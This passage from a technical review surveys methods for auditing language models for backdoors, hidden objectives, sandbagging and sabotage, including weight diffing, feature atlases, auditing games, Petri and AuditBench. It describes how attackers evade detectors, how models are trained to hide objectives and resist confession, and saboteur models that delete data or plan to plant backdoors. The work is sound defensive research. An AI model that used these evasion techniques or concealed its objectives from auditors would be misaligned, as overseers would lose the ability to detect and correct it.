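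The other apparent detection was of triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues, like Khilar, searched the matrices that read the residual stream, using the right singular vectors of the weight change. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. But these words also ranked high in the controls, so the method had found words that the model had learned to attend to, whether or not they activated a backdoor. For the other two backdoors, it ranked "hate" and "whale" above the trigger, perhaps because every triggered answer in the training data repeated them.

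Decoys are a partial safeguard in Khilar's experiments, because a method that responds to any unusual prefix should sometimes return a decoy's word. But "ledger" appeared in the trigger and in two decoys, so the model probably saw it more often than words that appeared in only one decoy. In one test with six earlier trigger phrases, Khilar used a clean reference model that had also seen the prefixes. The method then recovered four triggers instead of six, and both failures returned a word from a decoy. Some of the signal may therefore come from how often a word appeared in training, but the four successes suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

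Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their controls do not represent a harmless model trained to talk about whales. That model's weight difference would also contain "whale", and the auditor would have to decide whether the supplier had a good reason for that training.

### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tested the method against attackers who try to avoid it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the first six layers, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker also disguised those layers with harmless training, the method found one in 10 of 12. But it failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor lay deeper than the scanned layers and the attacker had disguised the scanned layers. Scanning more layers didn't help, because some layers produce high standard scores even in clean models and can mask the signal from a backdoored layer.

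The most serious attack was to train the model against Khilar's score. In tests on eight models, four for each of two trigger phrases, the method never returned a trigger token. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual group of matrices, so Khilar suggests that reporting the top token from each group would have caught it. However, for one of the phrases, that group was in layer 12, which the standard scan doesn't cover. Nobody has measured how many false leads the longer list would produce.

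Khilar also tried three rules for choosing which layers to examine based on how much each layer had changed. Attackers defeated two of them with little effort and came close to defeating the third. Such rules let the attacker influence where the auditor looks, so Khilar settled on a fixed set of layers that depends on the suspect model as little as possible.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two kinds of evasion on the model that brings up whales after a string. They compared the weight methods with Diff Mining and with the Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, both of which look for traces of fine-tuning when the model processes ordinary text. One kind of evasion removes those traces, and the other, tested in two versions, disguises the change in the matrices that the weight methods examine. The table shows the rank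 of the best whale-related word.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Traces on ordinary text removed | Weight change disguised, version A | Weight change disguised, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, improved lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation Difference Lens, improved lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
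| Diff Mining | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

Removing traces did not affect the weight methods, and disguising the weights did not affect the other methods. No method resisted both, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running one of each kind. That would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one kind of comparison. The researchers did not test both evasions in one model, and a careful attacker might well combine them.

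Removing traces may be somewhat less effective in practice than these results suggest, because the attacker suppressed exactly the words that the researchers used to score the methods. Other words associated with the behaviour might still have appeared. This caveat does not apply to disguising the weights, which defeated the comparison and did not depend on knowing which words the auditor would look for.

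### Classifiers and the problem of scale

An auditor who receives a LoRA adapter already has the weight difference, because the adapter encodes it. Some researchers have used this to train classifiers that label an adapter clean or poisoned from its weights alone. According to Khilar, who summarises this work, the best classifiers reach an AUC of 1.00, using features such as the sizes and directions of the singular vectors' contributions. But they need many labelled examples; one study used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. They also don't identify the trigger or the behaviour of a poisoned adapter.

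In a study of adapters at different scales, which Khilar also describes, the AUC for separating clean from poisoned adapters fell from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with 7 billion. The threshold that worked at one size did not work at another, so an auditor would have to collect new labelled examples for each base model.

The TrojAI programme similarly concluded in its final report, quoted by Khilar, that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available and gets much worse on large, complex ones. This may be because a model with spare capacity can store a backdoor without changing its weights in a recognisable way, an explanation Khilar takes from other work.

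Legitimate fine-tuning could also hide a backdoor from the more informative methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only one model size, 4 billion weights, and poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of their fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a small number of poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would probably describe the legitimate part. An auditor could examine more directions, but each one adds a list of words to read, and most of those lists would be unrelated to a backdoor.

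## Reference feature atlases

Auditors can subtract one model's weights or activations from another's only if the two models have the same architecture. For a new generation of a model, or a model from a new supplier, there is often no trusted model with the same architecture. The auditor can still train a sparse autoencoder on the suspect model alone, but has to repeat the training for every new model and then work out what each feature means. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this repeated work a "transparency tax", because training, labelling and checking the features typically means processing billions of tokens.

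Features learned from a single model also lack a baseline. An auditor who finds a feature for emergency powers can't tell from that model alone whether the feature is a sign of tampering or one every language model has.

Researchers introduced the reference feature atlas in July 2026 to solve both problems. It is a dictionary of features learned once from several reference models. The auditor describes each new model using these features, without relearning or relabelling them, and then separately examines whatever they don't describe.

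Most of the atlas's components come from earlier work. Puri and colleagues took a labelled dictionary from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and aligned other models to it by running the same text through both. This let them find the parts of a Llama model that match the dictionary's features for secrets and deception. But the dictionary covers only what one model represents, and the method does not collect the features it lacks. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single sparse code for several models, with a separate decoder for each. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second autoencoder on the errors of a first, to capture features of a specialised field that the first one missed. The atlas combines these last two ideas.

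### How the atlas describes a new model

To build an atlas, the researchers run the same text through all $k$ panel models and record one vector per token from a chosen layer of each, $h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)$. An encoder $E_A$ turns these vectors into a single sparse code $z_A$, and each model has its own decoder $D_i$ that tries to recover that model's vector from the code:

$$z_A(x) = E_A\big(h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i(x) = D_i\, z_A(x)$$

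Each number in the code is the activation of one feature, and column $j$ of $D_i$ is the vector that represents feature $j$ in model $i$. This design extends the crosscoder from two models to several. The BatchTopK rule keeps only the strongest features active, and the researchers suggest keeping 100 to 200 per token.

Training minimises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), added up over the panel. For one model, it is

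$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert h(x) - \hat{h}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h(x) - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the model's average vector. An FVU of 0 means that the decoder recovers every vector perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time. After training, a language model writes a description of each feature from the texts in which it is most active. These descriptions are hypotheses, but an auditor can check them once and reuse them.

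To attach a new model, the auditor keeps the atlas fixed and fits only a decoder for that model, $D_\star$, on neutral text:

$$D_\star = \arg\min_D \sum_x \lVert h_\star(x) - D\, z_A(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert D\rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression, a standard calculation in which the constant $\lambda$ penalizes large decoder entries. It is far quicker than training a dictionary. However, the code $z_A$ comes from the panel's activations, so the auditor has to run every panel model, as well as the suspect, on each text, and line up the tokens if the models split words differently.

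The result has two parts, which the researchers call channels. The atlas channel shows how strongly the new model represents each known feature. For model $m$ and feature $j$, whose vector is $d_{m,j}$, this strength is roughly

$$a_{m,j} = \log \frac{\lVert d_{m,j}\rVert}{\text{median}_\ell\, \lVert d_{m,\ell}\rVert}$$

Dividing by the model's median vector length makes models comparable even if their vectors differ in size. The auditor can then rank all the models by how strongly they represent, say, requests for phishing emails.

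The residual channel contains what the atlas could not reconstruct:

$$r_\star(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star\, z_A(x)$$

Suppose the suspect model recommends a dessert brand that no panel model represents. The panel models all represent desserts and recommendations, so the atlas can account for those parts of the vector, but the brand should remain in $r_\star$. The auditor trains a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on these residuals and examines its features.

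### How much the panel leaves unexplained

The researchers used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases of 65,536 features on 150 million tokens each. They left Mistral out of Atlas A and Qwen out of Atlas B so that each omitted model could serve as the new model.

Mistral attached to Atlas A with an FVU of 0.59, and Qwen attached to Atlas B with an FVU of 0.73. The panel's features therefore accounted for 41% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 27% in Qwen's, leaving most of the variation in the residual. Both models were ordinary public versions with nothing planted in them, so a large residual is not a sign of tampering.

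The researchers also replaced each model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Qwen's loss rose by 1.04 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell to about a third of its usual value on average. For the four panel members of Atlas B, this probability fell by at most a tenth.

The researchers attribute Qwen's poor fit to its absence from the panel. When Qwen was a panel member, in Atlas A, its FVU was 0.53, and its next-token predictions changed only a seventh as much as when it was left out. But leaving a model out raises its FVU anyway. Mistral's rose from 0.35 as a member of Atlas B to 0.59 outside Atlas A, slightly more than Qwen's did. Qwen does stand out on another measure, the similarity between its profile of feature strengths and those of the panel models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect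 match, Qwen averaged 0.34 and Mistral 0.71. How different a model looks from the panel therefore depends on the measure, so an auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

The FVU figures also need a consistent definition. The researchers report 0.117 for a copy of Mistral in which they had planted an objective. A small adapter can't have cut the FVU fivefold, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. For example, one method might average over the vector's dimensions while the other pools them. An auditor who set a threshold using one definition and applied it to figures calculated with the other would get either meaningless alarms or no alarms at all.

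Structure can also end up in the residual because the atlas lacked the capacity to represent it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B failed to reconstruct a good deal of linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have learned. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text missed less of it. A residual feature about medicine might therefore be present in every panel model but missing from the atlas.

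*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) trains shared and model-specific dictionaries together instead of one after the other. When reused on a model it had not been trained on, the shared dictionary accounted for about half of the variation. The models process images rather than text, so this supports the general idea of reusing features but does not replicate the atlas.

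### The Lunaria Mousse test

The researchers trained LoRA adapters for three invented objectives to test whether the residual channel can reveal a hidden objective. The first made a model promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The second made it argue for Ptolemaic epicycles, the circles on circles ancient astronomers used to explain how the planets move. The third made it promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. They merged each adapter into both Mistral and Qwen, producing six altered models.

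For the version of Mistral that promotes the dessert, they first fitted a decoder on 52,622 pairs of matching tokens from 300 neutral documents. They then collected the model's answers to prompts that bring out the promotion and to similar prompts that do not, and calculated the residuals for 17,056 token positions, 9,991 of them from the promotion prompts' answers. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features, with 16 active at a time, on these residuals. Finally, they ranked the features by how much more active they were in answers to the promotion prompts than in answers to the similar prompts.

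The top feature was most active on phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes". The planted feature ranked first for all three objectives in all six runs, three for Mistral and three for Qwen.

On Mistral, the researchers compared this with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on each altered model, and with a crosscoder trained on that model and Llama 3.1. The last column of the table shows how many times more active the six highest-ranked features were in answers with the objective than in other answers.

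| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank of the planted feature | Median activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas with residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens, plus 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |

The researchers explain that the atlas removes shared vocabulary and the habits of a chat assistant before the second dictionary is trained, so that these don't take up features that could represent the planted objective. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the atlas's effect, because the dictionaries were also trained on different data. The residual dictionary was trained on only 360 transcripts, and the objective appeared throughout them. The other two had the same number of features but were trained on 400 million tokens, nearly all of which must have been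 other text. An autoencoder trained on the same 360 transcripts without the atlas might also have ranked the objective first. The clinical autoencoders in *Resurrecting the Salmon* suggest that a narrow training set alone makes a considerable difference.

The crosscoder was also at a disadvantage because its reference model was Llama. An auditor with access to the original Mistral could have used that instead, leaving the adapter as almost the only difference to find. The baselines did reasonably well. An auditor can read twelve features in a few minutes, and judging by the activation ratios, the baselines' top features separated the two groups of answers slightly better than the atlas's did. The atlas's clearest advantage is that it saves compute, but only if it is used to audit several models, since somebody has to train it first.

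### Switching the objective off

A feature that is active when the model mentions Lunaria Mousse might only register the words, without helping to produce them. The researchers therefore altered the model's activations while it was writing. They combined the vectors of the six highest-ranked residual features, weighted by how active each one was, and added a negative multiple of the result at every step:

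$$h_\star \leftarrow h_\star + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j\, d_j, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $d_j$ is the vector of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its average activation in the answers that show the objective. Without the intervention, all the answers to the relevant prompts showed the objective. On average across the six altered models, 58.8% still did at $\alpha = -14$, 5% at $-15$, and none at $-16$. Altering only the activations for the prompt had no effect even at $-64$, which suggests that the promotion arises as the model writes the answer rather than being determined beforehand.

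This is better evidence than the ranking because it shows that the direction can control the behaviour. But the fall from 58.8% to zero over such a narrow range could also mean that the intervention was starting to break the model's answers. The researchers acknowledge that it can make them generic. Their check on harmless prompts can't rule this out, because it measured how often the objective appeared in answers that never showed it even without the intervention, and that rate would stay at zero however badly the answers deteriorated. It would be more informative to apply a push of the same strength in a random direction and to measure how useful the answers remain.

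The known features of the atlas channel can also steer a model. The researchers found features that distinguished refusal from compliance and strengthened them while the models processed 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. The harmless requests were a real test here because they would have revealed a general tendency to refuse. The result also shows that features learned without a model can still correspond to something that affects a model's behaviour.

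### Qwen's political framing

The researchers also used the residual channel on the unaltered Qwen model. They trained a residual dictionary on neutral web text for both Qwen and Mistral, then compared 96 transcripts on political subjects with 96 on neutral institutional subjects. In the atlas channel, both models showed much the same features, for subjects such as public order, civil liberties, media regulation and elections.

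In the residual channel, Qwen's most distinctive features concerned restrictions under emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, claims of election irregularities, and arguments that put law and order ahead of individual rights. Mistral had its own political features, including ones about refusing protest permits in the name of public order and treating sanctions as diplomatic pressure. Since both models have political features in the residual, an auditor has to read what those features are about.

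When the researchers suppressed Qwen's group of features, the share of answers that declined to engage with a political question fell from 100% to 64%. On social issues, the share that relied on law-and-order arguments fell from 100% to 42%. Each figure comes from 1,000 answers, 50 to each of 20 prompts. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed, so the intervention did not simply damage the model.

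Those starting values of 100% are a weakness. The researchers selected prompts on which Qwen always refused or always used the framing, and they found no political prompts on which it was neutral. Any disturbance that affects political answers can therefore only lower the numbers. An automatic rubric scored the answers, with no human check. The researchers have withheld the prompts because they are politically sensitive, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

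The researchers stress that the finding also depends on which models are in the panel. They describe the four models in Atlas B as Western-trained. If the panel had included a model with a background more like Qwen's, the atlas might have learned the same framing as an ordinary feature, leaving nothing in the residual.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares a newer Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, with a different reference, Llama 3.1 8B. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. A reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push it to become common to both. One of Qwen's reserved features represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and altering it switched censorship on and off. Llama had a reserved feature for American exceptionalism, which made it assert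 that the United States was superior.

Their result makes it more plausible that Qwen models have a real political slant. It also suggests that Llama, which helped define what was normal in Atlas B, has one. Neither method explains how a slant arose. Anthropic, describing Jiralerspong and Bricken's work, says such features could come from deliberate decisions by the developer or unintentionally from the training data.

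### Hidden triggers, shared faults and false alarms

In the Lunaria Mousse test, the auditor already had a set of answers that promoted the dessert and could have seen the behaviour by reading one of them, before training a dictionary. The ranking showed that the method can find the internal features behind a known behaviour, which is useful for confirming or suppressing it. The test did not show whether an auditor could discover the objective without knowing where to look.

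The political audit comes closer to a real search because the researchers chose a subject rather than a known behaviour. An auditor could do the same with food, medicine, elections, programming and a few hundred other subjects, contrasting each with neutral text and reading the top residual features. An objective like promoting Lunaria Mousse might well turn up under desserts. The search would probably miss a backdoor that needs a secret string, because the model would not show the behaviour in any of the transcripts. None of the experiments included a model with a trigger that the auditor did not know.

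The panel creates a second blind spot. If all the reference models learned the same fault, for instance from the same poisoned web pages, it will count as normal and not appear in the residual. A trait that only one panel model has may also get a feature in the atlas, since the code has to reconstruct every model. An auditor who reads only the residual would then miss that trait in the suspect, but could find it by looking in the atlas channel for features that are strong in the suspect and in just one reference model.

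The paper and its appendices also give no false positive rate for clean fine-tunes. The researchers' controls were harmless prompts given to a model with a planted objective. They did not run the whole procedure on a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. The ranking always has a feature in first place, whether or not anything is wrong. If a bakery had trained Mistral to answer questions about its own cakes, the same steps would probably have put the names of those cakes at the top.

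Related methods show why this control matters. In a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder found more of the concepts unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. That is reasonable if somebody has time to investigate each flagged feature.

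*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, warns that a crosscoder can find apparently specific features even when there is no systematic difference. It therefore compares each crosscoder with a null version, and draws conclusions from the specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many of them and sufficient coverage. A similar rule for an atlas would compare the suspect model's residual features with those of clean models.

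Auditors should also check how a paper defines a false positive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0% across ten model organisms, but it counts a false positive whenever a method fails to find a feature that controls the planted behaviour, which most people would call a miss. The figure therefore means that the method worked on all ten altered models, and does not measure how often it would flag a clean one. The paper also reports that its signal appears only when the models genuinely differ, which is closer to the evidence that the atlas lacks.

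### Checking a new release with an atlas

A model's developer or a regular buyer could use an atlas to examine each new version before adopting it. They would need to use the same panel, layer and texts for every release. Changing the panel changes the meaning of "unusual", so earlier and later results would not be comparable. The atlas's developers suggest building the panel from models already vetted for safety. They describe the result as a record of what the panel covers, and say that an uncovered feature deserves review but is not automatically unsafe.

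Next, the auditor attaches both the candidate and the previous version, using the same neutral text for each. An FVU of 0.73 for a new Qwen model would say little by itself, because the previous one scored 0.73 too. A rise to 0.80 would be more interesting. But FVU is an average over everything the model represents, and a narrow hidden behaviour could leave it almost unchanged. The auditor should therefore also compare the strength of each feature in the two versions:

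$$\Delta a_j = a_{\text{new},j} - a_{\text{old},j}$$

A large drop in a feature for harmful requests might mean that fine-tuning has weakened the model's ability to recognise them. The drop has to be measured within one model family, because absolute values can be misleading across families. In Atlas B, the strength of a feature for requests about violence and other serious crimes was 0.16 in Qwen and 0.41 in Mistral, yet Qwen refused harmful requests far more often.

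The auditor then examines the residuals. Two dictionaries trained separately may divide the same content into different features, so it would be better to train one dictionary on the residuals of both versions and look for features that have become more active. The texts should cover many subjects and include the model's own answers, since the planted objectives appeared only while the model was writing.

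For each suspicious feature, the auditor would read the texts that activate it most, then suppress and strengthen it to see whether the behaviour changes. The auditor should do the same with a random direction. To check whether the feature is absent from the panel, the auditor could borrow a test from Jiralerspong and Bricken. They fit a separate linear map between two models, use it to translate a feature from one to the other, and steer both. If the second model behaves the same way, the feature was probably not exclusive to the first.

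If the previous version has the same architecture, comparing activations or weights directly is simpler and probably more sensitive. The atlas is most useful when a change in architecture rules out that comparison, or when both versions might share a fault that the panel lacks. It also gives features stable labels, so an auditor can track them across releases.

Nobody has yet tested an atlas in this role, and a developer would need several measurements before relying on one. The most urgent is the false positive rate on clean models fine-tuned for many purposes, each processed exactly like a suspect model. Khilar's weight comparison used clean models in a similar way to learn each token's normal score. Even if 60 clean fine-tunes raised no alarms, the true rate could still be about 5%. The same models would provide thresholds for FVU, changes in feature strength and activity in the residual.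 Without them, whoever reads the features has to decide what counts as an alarm.

The method also needs tests with hidden triggers, objectives that appear in only a few answers, models trained to conceal them, and attackers who try to evade it. An atlas is useful because it stays fixed, but an attacker who obtains the same panel could train a backdoor to stay within its features, much as attackers trained models against Khilar's score.

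Larger models may be harder to audit. The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion weights. If a much larger model represents many things that a panel of small models does not, its residual will be large and varied, and a hidden objective will be harder to find. A panel of larger models would help, but the auditor would have to run all of them on every text.

No independent team has published a replication. The developers plan to release their code, which would let others repeat the Lunaria Mousse test with the missing controls, starting with an autoencoder trained on the same transcripts without an atlas.

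## Whole audits tested on models with known secrets

Researchers test complete investigations with auditing games, in which a red team plants a behaviour in a model and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Like a real auditor, the blue team has to decide which methods to try, which clues to follow and when to stop. Researchers who test a single method, by contrast, usually know what it ought to find.

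### Four teams and one model

Anthropic published its blind audit of the Haiku model in March 2025. The red team had taught the model a list of 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make and trained it to exploit them as its hidden objective. One was that reward models give low scores to any answer that attributes a model's behaviour to flaws in its training, so hiding the objective was part of pursuing it. During reinforcement learning, the red team also rewarded the model for keeping the objective hidden when given prompts designed to expose it.

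The model still had the information the auditors would need. When the red team asked it directly about the fictional Oxford study that discovered the mistakes, it described the study and listed all 52 mistakes. An auditor therefore only had to learn that the study existed.

The blue teams had up to three days. They began with an open search for anything concerning. The red team would then ask them to explain why the model ended its poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed mistakes of reward models and identify more than 90% of those mistakes.

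Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, as a developer's own auditors might. The data included 4.5 million passages of pretraining text, of which about 1 in 10,000 came from the invented documents about reward models. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model through an interface. Anthropic recorded how long each team took to discover the invented mistakes.

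| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Autoencoder features and prefilling | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no autoencoders | Prefilling and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Interface only | No discovery | Over 14 | Over 70 |

One researcher solved the game for Team 1 by giving the model sentences about AI systems with concerning behaviours and looking at which autoencoder features became active. The second sentence activated a feature for reward models' mistakes, and the training texts that activated the same feature included the invented documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search by meaning with the same sentence would also have found those documents. Autoencoders did better than this kind of search on some other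 prompts.

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film at the end of an answer. Through related features, the team found 44 training examples in which the red team had forgotten to delete the model's private reasoning. The team then prefilled answers with the label that marked this reasoning, which revealed more habits. When the team put the habits in a single prompt, the feature for reward models' mistakes was the eighth most active.

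Team 3 prefilled the model's answers with the start of a private note about what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the documents by luck. It had searched for the name of a fictional person in one of the examples, and the same name appeared in the documents because the language model that wrote them often reused the same few names.

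Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits. It had some good clues, such as the model's average self-rating of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). But the team could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that the developer had trained each habit directly. The other teams could see that this was wrong, because most of the training data looked like normal conversation and contained no examples of some of the habits.

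Since Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, the game does not directly show which mattered more. However, Team 3 never used its access to the weights, so the lack of data probably explains Team 4's loss. Anthropic believes Team 4 could have won in principle, because Team 3 had learned of the Oxford study from the model's answers alone.

Real audits may be harder than this one. The model's objective depended on facts that a few hundred documents stated outright, whereas an objective that arose from many small influences in training might leave no such documents. The 90-minute time also makes the audit look easier than it was. Anthropic had planned only one team with autoencoders, but a member in New York finished before most of the others were awake in California. The organisers then split the team, and the remaining members took 11 hours.

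### An open copy that keeps its secret better

Team 3's approach might fail on a model with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study. In Anthropic's original model, the mistakes came up in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's turn, and in 11.4% when it completed an unfinished text about the assistant. Both techniques worked on the copy at first, but almost never worked after the researchers trained it against confession. An automated interrogator also failed, even when it could prefill the model's answers or already knew the secret.

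A feature from an autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model was active in the copy's activations wherever the copy exploited one of the mistakes, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents that described the mistakes. But it is also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew the objective when they noticed it. They are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

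### A game with innocent models

Anthropic's game used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so the teams could not wrongly accuse a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

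The red team made five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points. The other three did not sandbag and scored no more than 5 points below the models they came from. The red team could give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without flagging the others, and it could compare all five with a weaker model it knew to be clean.

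In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and applying linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

Reading and prompting failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. The innocent models, meanwhile, had distracting habits that made them look suspicious. The probes were more useful and correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests. But they also wrongly flagged innocent models with odd habits, and the blue team didn't know which warnings to trust.

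In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test, which exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed. But innocent models sometimes improved too, and the final score was still only two out of five. Fine-tuning on a different test, or on examples that discourage refusals, did not help. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on examples from the test itself as a precaution, because this training is more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

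The result shows that a determined red team can defeat a capable blue team, but not how often it would. There was only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B. In an easier trial game, reading and prompting mostly worked, although the blue team still missed a sandbagging model. The passwords may also have made the models unusually easy to restore by fine-tuning. A model that underperformed to pursue its own goal might resist fine-tuning.

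### Investigator agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An investigator agent can start over as many times as needed, so researchers can run it with and without a tool and measure the difference. It can also audit more models than a human team has time for.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same auditing game as Anthropic's human teams. With chat, data searches and interpretability tools, it succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The agents relied most on autoencoders and on searching the training data by meaning. They may succeed less often on other models, because the researchers had also used this game to develop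 the agent.

Two more agents have narrower jobs. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the suspicious conversations.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this last kind. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as a hospital that wants an AI system to review a patient's case. An auditor model plays the user and invents the files and software the suspect model appears to have access to. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation on 36 scales, including deception and self-preservation. The judge has to quote the conversation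 before summarizing it, which makes it less likely to invent details.

Petri depends heavily on the scenarios people give it. Anthropic reports that current models are not very good at thinking of strategies from scratch. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions or set up obviously artificial situations, and these problems are now less common but still occur. The scores are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own, since they depend on the mix of scenarios.

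Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an internal version of Petri paired with a human auditor. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two innocent versions. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 scenarios. The auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

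Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed lesser misbehaviour. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

The saboteurs were easy targets because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. One revealed its goal in a raw text completion, continuing the words "The next time I'm deployed," with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Neither Petri nor the auditor had tried this.

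### AuditBench

AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools on many models at once. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and planted each one with either transcripts or synthetic documents. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Both methods began with confessions from a version of Claude that played the model under hostile questioning. Another language model rewrote these confessions to remove the secret. The first method trained the model on the rewritten versions. The second, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training make 56 models.

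KTO was more effective at preventing confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts before any training against confession and on about 1% after KTO.

The investigator agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the suspect and write the suspect's system prompt, and in most settings it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 settings, more than 11,000 in all. The table shows average success rates for some of these settings.

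| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three ways to take a model outside its usual role as an assistant are text completion, user-turn sampling and prefilling. With scaffolding, the agent doesn't have to write every input itself, because another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, runs them on the model being audited and returns the results. For honesty steering, the researchers subtract the model's activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one, then add the difference to its activations as it responds.

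The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest class of model, trained on documents without KTO, and 22.2% for the hardest, trained on transcripts with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest class, probably because it prompts a model trained on documents to write more of the same kind of text. On the hardest class, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by 2.1 percentage points. With 224 audits per tool in each class, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

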